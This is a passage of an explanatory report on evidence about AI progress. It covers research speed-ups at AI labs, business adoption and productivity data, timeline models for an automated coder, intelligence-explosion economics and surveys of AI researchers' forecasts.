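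Even so, the assessment is better evidence than a staff poll. METR saw data from several stages of model development, and Mowshowitz writes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He also writes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The published data make a real acceleration at Anthropic likely, but they provide much less support for a speed-up of exactly two times, and the case that AI caused most of the acceleration rests on METR's judgement.

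### OpenAI's trend

OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, also tracks the capabilities of the company's models over time, using a measure called "OpenAI ECI". OpenAI classes it as an output of research, alongside lines of code changed and experiments. It measures progress more directly than the other two, since a company can write more code and run more experiments without getting better models.

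In September, OpenAI wrote that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress" but gave no multiplier. It expected overall progress to rise more slowly than measures of activity such as code and experiments. A faster rise in OpenAI's capability index would not by itself show that AI was the cause, because the company's computing power has also grown greatly. For Anthropic, METR had the internal company data to rule out faster growth in training compute.

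Epoch AI's public index allows a rough comparison across companies. Scores rose 20 points in the 14 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which scored 150. Over the next 15 months the record rose another 24 points, reaching 174 by November 2026, according to Globaia. The annual rate rose from about 17 points to 19, so recent progress was only about 1.1 times as fast as before.

This comparison probably understates the acceleration, because the earlier period includes the one-off jump from the first reasoning models. The top scores are also uncertain by about three points, so the ratio could be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.3. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the acceleration becomes visible only when the data include companies' unreleased models. That would be true if those models were pulling further ahead of the public ones. If their lead had stayed at about the same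 number of months, the public scores would eventually show the same growth rate.

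## How far AI has spread through other work

Many people outside the AI companies now use AI in their jobs, but the economy shows no sign that AI has automated most cognitive work. Such a large change would be easy to see in labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. If cognitive work filled half of all working hours and AI did half of that work, people could produce the same output in 75% of the time, and productivity would rise by a third. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that productivity in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. At that rate, productivity would take about 14 years to rise by a third.

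### What people use Claude for

Anthropic's Economic Index tracks how people use its Claude models. Claude reads anonymised transcripts and answers set questions about each one, such as what the task was, whether it was for work and how much Claude decided for itself. Anthropic then matches each task to the occupation it usually belongs to.

For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11%, and code and other technical work about a sixth. These figures leave out Claude Code, where much of the programming happens, and cover only ordinary chats and Cowork, an agent for office tasks. About 35% of weekday conversations were personal. People who used Claude for work most often wanted a document or report.

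Coding is the most common kind of work when Anthropic counts tasks instead of outputs. In its January edition, Anthropic (2026) found more than 3,000 different tasks, but the ten most common, mostly coding, made up 24% of conversations. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that their share had fallen to 19% by February. Meanwhile, coding was moving from chats to automated tools that send requests to Claude through an API, which lets programs communicate directly.

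Computer and mathematical occupations account for about 30% of Claude use but only 4% of American employment. Management accounts for 4% of sessions and 7% of employment, and physical jobs such as construction barely feature. Conversations about the highest-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many user turns as those about the lowest-paid third, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much in each turn. People seem to work with Claude on tasks from the highest-paid occupations more than they hand them over.

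Anthropic calls a conversation automated if the user gives Claude a task and little further input. Asking Claude to translate a document with a single instruction counts, and so does asking it to edit an email and then make it more casual. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business uses through the API were automated, compared with about 50% on claude.ai. The API figure had dropped sharply by February 2026, which PPC Land attributes to a change in classification, so 77% is a poor guide to how businesses use Claude now.

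How much people delegate depends partly on the product. When people write a blog post in chat or Cowork, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the median session that produces a blog post has one human prompt.

None of these figures measures how many whole jobs AI does. A company that has Claude translate a thousand routine documents adds a thousand automated uses but may still need all its translators for the difficult ones. The index also covers only one developer's models and can't show whether anyone used the results. Anthropic infers the occupation from the task, so a teacher who fixes a script counts towards programming. Claude also does the classifying, which carries the same risk of bias as in Anthropic's automation index.

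### How many firms use AI

Published estimates of the share of businesses that have adopted AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten. The lowest comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys American businesses every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives the bureau's latest national figure, and Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) breaks the results down by firm size. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) adds a survey of individuals. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) compares payment records from the finance company Ramp with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey.

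| Who counts as a user | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| American firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% | Early October 2026 |
| The same, for firms with at least 250 employees | 40.7% | Average of six surveys to early October 2026 |
| Individual Americans who use generative AI for work | 41% | November 2025 |
| American businesses in Ramp's records that paid for AI that month | 55.9% | September 2026 |
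| Firms in four countries, according to their executives | 69% | Published February 2026 |
| Organisations where McKinsey's respondents work | Nearly 90% | May and June 2026 |

The Census Bureau counts a two-person plumbing firm and a bank equally, whereas 36% of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Weighting firms by number of employees makes more sense for a question about labour. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses the Census Bureau's data, found that 18% of firms used AI around the start of 2026 and that these firms employed 32% of workers. If the same ratio still holds, firms employing somewhat over 40% of workers now use AI.

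The official series is also too short to show a long-term trend. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms only about AI used to produce goods or services. It then asked about AI used in any business function, which raised the measured share of firms using AI from about 10% to about 18%, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). Since October 2026, following an executive order, it has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI. Between those two changes, the share rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in just under eleven months. If it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, half of American firms would use AI by late 2029.

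AI adoption has recently been a little faster than firms expected. In surveys up to May 2026, 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By early October, more than 23% were already using it.

Many of these firms use AI very little. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled what they got done in that time, their output over a 40-hour week would rise by less than 4%. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

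The effect on jobs has been small too. When the Census Bureau asked firms last winter how AI had changed their total employment, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. These totals could hide changes in whom firms hire. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026), reports some evidence of effects on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations.

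### Revenue and productivity

Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The share of American firms using AI rose by about two fifths over nearly the same period, so most of the revenue growth must have come from heavier use by existing customers, sales abroad or business won from competitors. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, but at 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow 4.7-fold in a year.

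Revenue of $17 billion a quarter is $68 billion a year, or about 0.2% of American GDP. Customers presumably get more value from AI than they pay for it. But even if the benefit were five times the price, it would be only about 1% of GDP, and some of it would go to other countries.

GDP also includes spending on AI, which is a poor measure of how much work AI does. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026), a former White House economist, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small because companies import most of the equipment. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. These estimates exclude productivity gains, and Furman called the signs of such gains "debatable and not large".

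*AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai, reports Furman's rough estimate in July that AI had added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. That is equivalent to an average saving of 12 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week. He calculated that American productivity had grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, or more than 14% altogether, so AI accounted for only about a thirtieth of the growth.

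The latest annual figure is also 2.1%, so productivity is growing no faster than its recent average. Carollo and colleagues think the pickup in recent years mostly has causes that predate generative AI. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, is more sceptical than Furman. He told Yicai that productivity has fallen in 2026 once the calculation accounts for the extra equipment workers have.

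Some gains may be missing from the statistics. *AI, Productivity, and Work* by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that American executives perceived larger improvements than their firms' measured results showed. Better quality can be hard to measure, but people also overestimate how much AI helps them, as developers did in METR's first trial. Neither explanation would account for gains of a third going unmeasured.

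### Why use lags behind capability

A business saves money by giving a task to AI only if the whole process costs less than having a person do it. As a rough rule, that means:

c + (1 − p)w + qD < w

Here w is the cost of a person doing the task, and c is the cost of running the AI, instructing it and checking the result. The result is usable with probability p, and if it isn't, a person has to redo the task. D is the damage from a harmful mistake that nobody catches, and q is how much more likely such a mistake is with AI than with a person.

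Suppose a task costs $60 when a person does it. Using AI costs $20, mostly for someone's time, and the result is usable 80% of the time. The expected cost is $20 plus $12 for a person to redo the failures, a saving of $28. If AI adds one uncaught mistake per thousand tasks and each does $1,000 of damage, the expected cost rises by $1. If each does $50,000 of damage, it rises by $50, and AI becomes more expensive than the person. The same model could therefore be worth using for advertising copy but not for contracts.

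More reliable models raise p and lower q. Liability raises D, especially for professionals such as doctors and lawyers, who usually remain responsible for work they sign. Tasks that are hard to check have a high c. If the person who could do the $60 task in an hour needed 50 minutes to check the AI's work, AI would save nothing, even with its 80% success rate.

Scientists also use Claude disproportionately for data analysis, which is usually easier to check than an idea. An Anthropic study found that analysis took up 33.7% of their Claude sessions and 48.1% of their Claude Code sessions, but an estimated 27.6% of their working time. Yet EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that the scientists rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than analysis.

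Before its first task, an agent also needs access to a company's files and systems, and some of the information it needs may be known only to employees. When Anthropic asked Claude users which tasks AI would never be able to do, they most often answered that AI lacks the judgement and awareness of context their work requires. The share of their work that people thought AI could do was about ten percentage points lower among those with at least 15 years' experience than among those in their first year.

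Businesses may also have to reorganise. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) said that before electrification, factories drove their machines with belts from a large central engine. Electricity made a different kind of factory possible, but only for manufacturers willing to redesign their old ones. Furman sees a similar delay today. He told Yicai that some firms have become less productive because they employ many people to work out how to use AI. He said most haven't really started, and perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and made large gains.

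Some of the gap between benchmarks and use reflects what AI still can't do, rather than slow adoption. AI fails on most of the freelance projects researchers have tested. Better models could close that part of the gap quickly, but they would help less where liability rules or missing records limit use.

### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) also argued that change would be slow, and compared AI to electricity and the internet.

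Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. More capable AI doesn't remove such barriers by itself. They also point out that people resist self-driving cars even though they are safer than human drivers, and that some rules ban AI from giving legal advice. They think people can change these barriers, and they want institutions to reform, for example by making drug testing faster.

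The delay may be shorter than the comparison with electricity suggests, because a capable agent could help a company reorganise its work, which an electric motor could not do. New companies can also build their operations around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals. They would have the least advantage in fields such as medicine and law, where they need the same approvals as existing companies.

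AI research inside the labs faces fewer of these barriers. A lab needs no licence to let an agent write its code, controls its own data, can check much of the work with software, and has people who know how to use the models. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Output also rose outside engineering, where salespeople closed more deals and staff processed more contracts. A few companies could therefore automate much of their work while national statistics barely changed.

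Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even at Anthropic, employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week just to read everything their agents write. Tasks that are hard to check also remain hard inside a lab. When Kapoor and colleagues had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues still take automated AI research seriously and plan to repeat the test as models improve. The labs' advantages are therefore greatest in engineering and much smaller in choosing what to study.

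### What the lag does to a timeline

Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the American economy in 2030, treats AI's capability and the extent of its use as separate inputs. In its scenarios where AI raises economic growth to as much as twice the normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range.

Suppose the first system able to do most cognitive work appears in 2032. Businesses would automate most of that work by 2037 if adoption took five years, and by 2057 if it took 25. Slower adoption delays the automation of labour but doesn't change when the first capable system appears. Productivity growth of 2.1% is therefore strong evidence that AI has not yet automated most cognitive work, but much weaker evidence about when a system that could do so will exist.

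Slow adoption could still delay the first capable system somewhat, because customers' spending helps pay for computing power. There is no sign yet in Anthropic's revenue that customers are holding back, although revenue growth has slowed.

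## Models that turn trends into dates

Forecasters who want a date for the first highly capable system usually start from a trend, such as the growth of time horizons. But a trend alone doesn't show how capable a system must be to replace a company's programmers. A timeline model adds a defined milestone and an estimate of how far AI is from reaching it. Its builders give each uncertain input a range and run the calculation many times to produce a distribution of dates. Most recent models also include feedback, in which better AI speeds up the research that improves AI further.

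### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI, meaning one that could raise world economic growth to 20% or 30% a year. Nobody could calculate this directly, so she used biological comparisons, including the computation a human brain does while growing up and all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution. She then projected how fast chips would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and spending would rise, to estimate when a developer could afford a large enough training run.

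Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra was right that larger training runs would drive progress, which many researchers doubted at the time. Her biggest mistake was underestimating how quickly algorithms would become more efficient. The model assumed they would improve by 30% a year, but Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the actual rate at about 200%. Over ten years, training becomes 14 times as efficient at the assumed rate and 59,000 times as efficient at 200%. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on the other main parts of the model.

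The 2052 median could still be right, because AI that multiplies economic growth is a very demanding milestone. But a model with a sound overall structure can be off by decades because of one neglected number.

Two later models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, kept Cotra's method for estimating the training requirement and added AI's effect on research. Both split research into many tasks and use an estimate of how much more effective compute AI would need to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025).

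### Inside the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's own model simulates the leading AI company. It runs in a loop:

1. **Effective compute.** The company's training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of its software, S, gives effective compute, E = C × S.
2. **Coding ability.** As E grows, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve. The curve would level off at 105%, which lets it pass 100% at a definite date.
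3. **Coding labour.** The company divides its people and AI among the tasks. Extra work on one task is a poor replacement for work on another, so the tasks AI can't do hold back the rest.
4. **Experiments.** Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments the company can run. Four times as much labour working in parallel counts as only about twice as much.
5. **Research taste.** Better taste makes each experiment more useful. The builders assume that the best researcher in a thousand has 3.7 times the taste of a typical one. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces the researchers it surpasses.
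6. **Software progress.** Experiments multiplied by taste give research effort, which raises S. That raises E, and the loop starts again.

The automated coder arrives when AI can do the full range of coding tasks. After that, further acceleration comes mostly from taste. With Eli Lifland's original inputs, there was a 38% chance that improving taste alone would make progress faster and faster. The median simulation took five years to get from the automated coder to superintelligence. Lifland's own median was two years, and project leader Daniel Kokotajlo's was a year and a half. Both thought the model left out things that would speed up this stage.

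The original version was weakest in how it linked effective compute to coding ability. The forecasters used METR's time horizons to estimate this link, so they had to decide what time horizon an automated coder would need and whether each doubling of the horizon would be easier than the one before. Later doublings might be easier because an agent that can manage a one-year project may already have most of the skills needed for a two-year one.

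Suppose an automated coder is 12 doublings away and the next doubling takes 131 days. If every doubling takes equally long, the coder is 4.3 years away. If each takes 10% less time than the last, it is 2.6 years away, and if each takes 10% more, 7.7 years. The past data fit more than one of these patterns. In the full model, changing only how much longer or shorter each doubling is than the last could move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

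### The 2026 updates

In its first update, three months after publishing the model, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from 2032 to mid-2030. Changes of a year and a half in three months suggest that the exact dates aren't very reliable.

That summer, the AI Futures Project added two ways to date the automated coder without using time horizons. The one it trusts most uses engineers' coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the forecasters assume that the benefit, uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals:

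t = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which an automated coder exists, d is the doubling time of the benefit (uplift minus 1), and t is the time remaining. Kokotajlo estimates that u is 2, U is 20 and d is five months. The benefit must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from summer 2026, the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

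| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Time to the automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| The benefit doubles every 3.5 months | 15 months |
| The automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 months |
| Today's uplift is 1.04 | 44 months |

Kokotajlo considers 1.04 roughly a lower bound for today's uplift, based on METR's trials with developers. Even starting from that value delays the forecast date by less than two years, because the benefit doubles so often. The date therefore depends heavily on the doubling time, for which the evidence is poor.

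The estimated doubling time comes mainly from two surveys of Anthropic's staff. The first found a median uplift of 1.25 with a model from September 2025, and the second found an average of about 4 with Mythos Preview seven months later. Taken literally, these results imply that the benefit (uplift minus 1) doubled every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to three and a half months because Mythos Preview was unusually capable for its date, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again out of respect for colleagues who thought it was too short.

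The two surveys are hard to compare because the first covered only 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code. The forecasters accept that staff probably exaggerate, but argue that this would distort the growth rate only if the exaggeration had increased. That is true if people overstate the benefit by a constant factor, but not if they overstate their total speed by a constant factor. Dividing both survey results by 1.5, the overestimate in METR's first trial, gives 0.83 and 2.7. AI would then have been slowing staff down at the start, so the benefit would have started below zero and would have no doubling time.

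The other new method uses revenue. The leading developer's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. They expected revenue growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year. Anthropic's third-quarter growth was equivalent to 4.7-fold a year, slightly below that range. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers, neither of which is a good indicator of coding ability.

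All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder. Kokotajlo found the agreement striking and became slightly more confident. But it is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent estimates would be, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift formula before choosing his inputs for the full model.

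Overall, the summer update moved the forecasts slightly earlier. The forecasters also began to simulate the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms. Adding this delay made very rapid progress after the automated coder less likely in their forecasts.

Brendan Halstead and Lifland both adjust the model's results. With Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland pushes his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data.

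### A model with eight inputs

Thomas Kwa built METR's simpler model in about 15 hours to see whether the conclusions depended on all that detail. It has eight inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't use time horizons. Two equations do most of the work. The first gives f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

f / (1 − f) = (E / H)^v

E is effective compute again, H is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how quickly extra effective compute turns into automation. The second equation gives the rate at which software efficiency improves:

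dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is the number of human researchers, who work only on the tasks AI can't do, and f is the share of tasks it can do. When f is 50%, each remaining task gets twice as many people as it would without automation, and when f is 99%, it gets a hundred times as many. C is computing power. The exponents α and ζ describe how much labour and computing power contribute, and β describes how much harder improvements become as software gets better.

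A rough calculation shows where the date comes from. Kwa assumed that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. With v near the middle of his range, going from 50% automation to 99% requires about 490,000 times as much effective compute, which takes 5.1 years at that rate. It takes 2.7 years with the fastest automation he considered and 7.5 years with the slowest.

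The full model starts a little lower, with AI able to do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026. It assumes that growth in computing power slows after 2029 and that automation speeds up software research. Its median date for 99% automation is 2032.

Kwa made several assumptions that make his forecast later. In his model, AI never automates the last fraction of research, and work on one task can't replace work on another. He thinks any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

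That is too strong, because the model treats research taste as part of the same smooth curve as coding. If taste improves much more slowly, as the TASTE results suggest it might, AI could take over the coding while people still do the most important part of the research. Kwa also took his inputs from other timeline models and from asking colleagues, so his result does not independently confirm the AI Futures Model. He wanted to test the model on past years but couldn't, because AI did too little research before 2025.

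### When progress feeds on itself

Both models rely on a standard equation from the economics of innovation. If A is the level of AI software and R is research effort, then:

growth rate of A = c × A^(−β) × R^λ

The constant c sets the starting pace. A larger β means that discoveries get harder more quickly. The exponent λ determines how much extra effort raises the pace. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort doubles it. With a fixed number of human researchers, R stays the same while A rises, so growth slows.

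Now suppose AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. R is then proportional to A, and replacing R with kA gives:

growth rate of A = c × k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as software improves. If the two are equal, growth stays constant, and if λ is smaller, it slows down. Researchers usually report the ratio r = λ/β, which must be above 1 for progress to accelerate.

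*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) reviews the evidence on this ratio. Its co-authors include Bengio and Hinton, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. But the 90% intervals are wide, and two of the three extend below 1, the lowest to 0.38.

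Averaging the three areas gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of A then makes growth 1.31 (2^0.39) times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks.

These figures can't hold for long, because if doubling times kept shrinking at this rate, progress would become infinite within about 19 months. Chan and colleagues accept that the equation breaks down in the limit, because some problems must be solved in order and chip speed is limited. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* deals with this by assuming that software has a maximum efficiency and that returns get worse as software approaches it.

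A λ of 1.40 is also suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, although larger teams usually duplicate some work. Computing power was growing over the same period, so the estimate probably counts some progress from extra chips as progress from researchers. There may also be errors in the other direction, because most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and a more capable AI researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

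The equation for A also assumes that AI has already automated all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for the present, when people still do part of it. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, research productivity must rise by about 15% for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

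They compare this with what Anthropic's staff reported. If AI made researchers four times as productive while Claude gained 16 points, productivity rose by about 9% per point. By this estimate, the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though they think it is getting stronger.

The 15% threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. With Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold and the other inputs unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, which the reported gain would exceed. If AI had only doubled productivity, however, the gain would be about 4% per point, below either threshold. The available data therefore can't establish whether the labs have passed the threshold.

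Progress could also accelerate in some abilities and not others. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to improve rapidly at work that is easy to check, such as optimising code, than at everything people would pay it to do. An automated coder might then arrive early, but AI that outperforms professionals in most jobs might not arrive much sooner.

### Whether a shortage of chips would break the loop

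If AI could do all AI research, a leading company such as OpenAI could have about 20 million AI researchers. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do one day of a researcher's work. Chan and colleagues put the uncertainty in the estimate at a factor of ten either way. The AI researchers would all have to share the company's chips for experiments.

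The dispute is over how much they could discover with those chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tries to measure how easily research labour can replace computing power, and gets opposite answers from two reasonable models. In the first, labour replaces computing power easily, so the loop could continue on a fixed stock of chips. The second accounts for frontier experiments needing more computing power as training runs grow. In that model, labour can hardly replace computing power, so extra researchers achieve little without extra chips.

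More efficient algorithms wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. If an experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run, and better algorithms improve both equally, the company can still run only the same number of experiments.

Much then depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work at large scale. Scaling laws show that they sometimes can, and millions of AI systems doing research might find better ways to make these predictions. But some methods, such as transformers, show their advantages only in large models. Companies' use of computing power suggests that experiments matter a great deal. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went to experiments and other work outside final training runs.

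Suppose the average λ of 1.40 reflects growth in both researchers and chips. Labour would then have to account for at least 72% of the effect (1.01 / 1.40) to keep λ above β. Labour's exponent in Redwood Research's formula is 0.55, which would lower λ to 0.77 and make progress slow down. This calculation is rough and its inputs are uncertain, but it shows that a moderate dependence on chips would be enough to stop the acceleration.

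*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves experiments aside and compares two kinds of software progress. Efficiency gains let a company run more copies of an AI system, but only on tasks it can already do, while capability gains reduce the number of tasks that need people. If research needs every kind of task, extra copies soon stop helping, so acceleration depends on AI learning to do the tasks that still need people.

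The dispute matters more for what happens after the automated coder arrives than for when it arrives. Companies will keep adding chips until then, so the loop doesn't have to run on a fixed supply. In METR's model, changing the relative importance of labour and computing power shifts the date of 99% automation only modestly, because both are growing quickly.

### What moves the date most

When faster research speeds up progress by a constant multiplier, the time left to a milestone is divided by that multiplier. If a milestone is ten years away at the old pace, a multiplier of 2 brings it to five years. The table also shows what happens when the multiplier changes along the way.

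| Progress multiplier | Time to make ten years of progress |
|---|---|
| 1 throughout | 10 years |
| 1.3 throughout | 7.7 years |
| 2 throughout | 5 years |
| 2 for two years, then back to 1 | 8 years |
| 2 at first, rising steadily by 1 each year | 2.9 years |

A forecaster has to know which trend the multiplier applies to. METR's twofold estimate for Anthropic, for example, is relative to the pace before October 2025. Someone who extrapolates from 2026 data has already included that acceleration, so doubling the speed again would count it twice.

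The multiplier also matters less than the distance to the milestone. If one person thinks the automated coder needs four more years of progress at the old pace and another thinks generalist AI needs forty, they can agree on a multiplier of 2 and still expect their milestones in two and twenty years, respectively. Running the models can't settle that disagreement, because the distance is an input their builders have to choose, as a required time horizon, an uplift of 20 or a value for v.

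Sensitivity tests point the same way. In the original AI Futures Model, changing the assumption about how quickly effective compute turns into the ability to do longer tasks moved the date of the automated coder by 21 years. In METR's model, slow automation and a high β delay the result most, but a β of 0.9 alone moves the median only to 2034. Only both together push the date past 2036.

The narrower range in METR's model partly reflects the narrow ranges its author chose. Sarma and colleagues note that the central estimates from models of this kind now fall in the 2030s, and they want independent researchers to challenge the assumptions and compare the predictions with what happens. The uplift method would be among the easiest to test. If Kokotajlo's estimates are right, coding uplift should pass 6 by the autumn of 2027, and a well-designed trial could check whether it has.

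## What surveyed experts and forecasters expect

The dates from timeline models depend on inputs that a few forecasters chose, while surveys collect the views of many more people. Median dates in recent surveys range from 2030 to 2116, and much of that range comes from how the organisers worded their questions and whom they asked.

### What AI researchers said in 2023

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues emailed about 20,000 people who had published in five leading AI conferences and one journal the year before, offering $50 for taking part. Of those the emails reached, 15% responded, or 2,778 people. A journal published the results in October 2025, but the answers date from two years earlier, before the first reasoning models.

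Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve for a milestone. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and then averaged the curves. The table shows when the average curve reaches 10% and 50%.

| Milestone | Chance | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (every task) | 10% | 2029 | 2027 |
| High-level machine intelligence (every task) | 50% | 2060 | 2047 |
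| Full automation of labour (every occupation) | 10% | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation of labour (every occupation) | 50% | 2164 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which researchers expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved by only one year. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, changed much less, moving earlier by one year on average.

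### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

The two milestones should almost coincide, but the 2023 dates for them are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues gave the questions to random subsets of respondents, so a difference in who answered is unlikely to explain the gap. Adamczewski published the answers as people gave them, before any curve-fitting or averaging. These are the medians:

| What respondents had to estimate | Every task | Every occupation |
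|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

The gap is already present in the raw answers, where the median year respondents gave for a 50% chance was 2043 for tasks and 2093 for occupations.

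The order of the questions may partly explain why respondents gave later dates for the full automation of jobs than for the automation of every task. Before giving a date for full automation, they estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were computing and mathematical jobs, which are close to the respondents' own work. Someone who has just thought about the jobs that are hardest to automate will probably give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which may also have led them to give earlier dates.

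Averaging also widens the gap. Adamczewski found that opinion about occupations is extremely polarised: for 2100, one large group of respondents put the chance of full automation near zero and another near 100%. The average curve passes 50% only once the doubters' probabilities have risen enough, and it doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Few researchers, then, had 2116 in mind.

A second framing effect comes from the answer format, which varied within each question. Half the respondents named years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. On the question about tasks, the first group's median answer was that the chance would reach 50% in 20 years. The second group's median for the chance within 20 years was 30%. Fitting and averaging the answers put the 50% date 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which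 format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

They also estimated the date less directly, by asking how far each respondent's own area of AI had come towards human level since that person started working in it, and extending that pace into the future. The median projection reached human level in 19 years. That is much closer to the 24 years forecast for tasks than to the 93 years for occupations, which suggests that the earlier date better reflects how researchers see their own fields. But AI could match people in every research area, such as computer vision, long before it could do every job.

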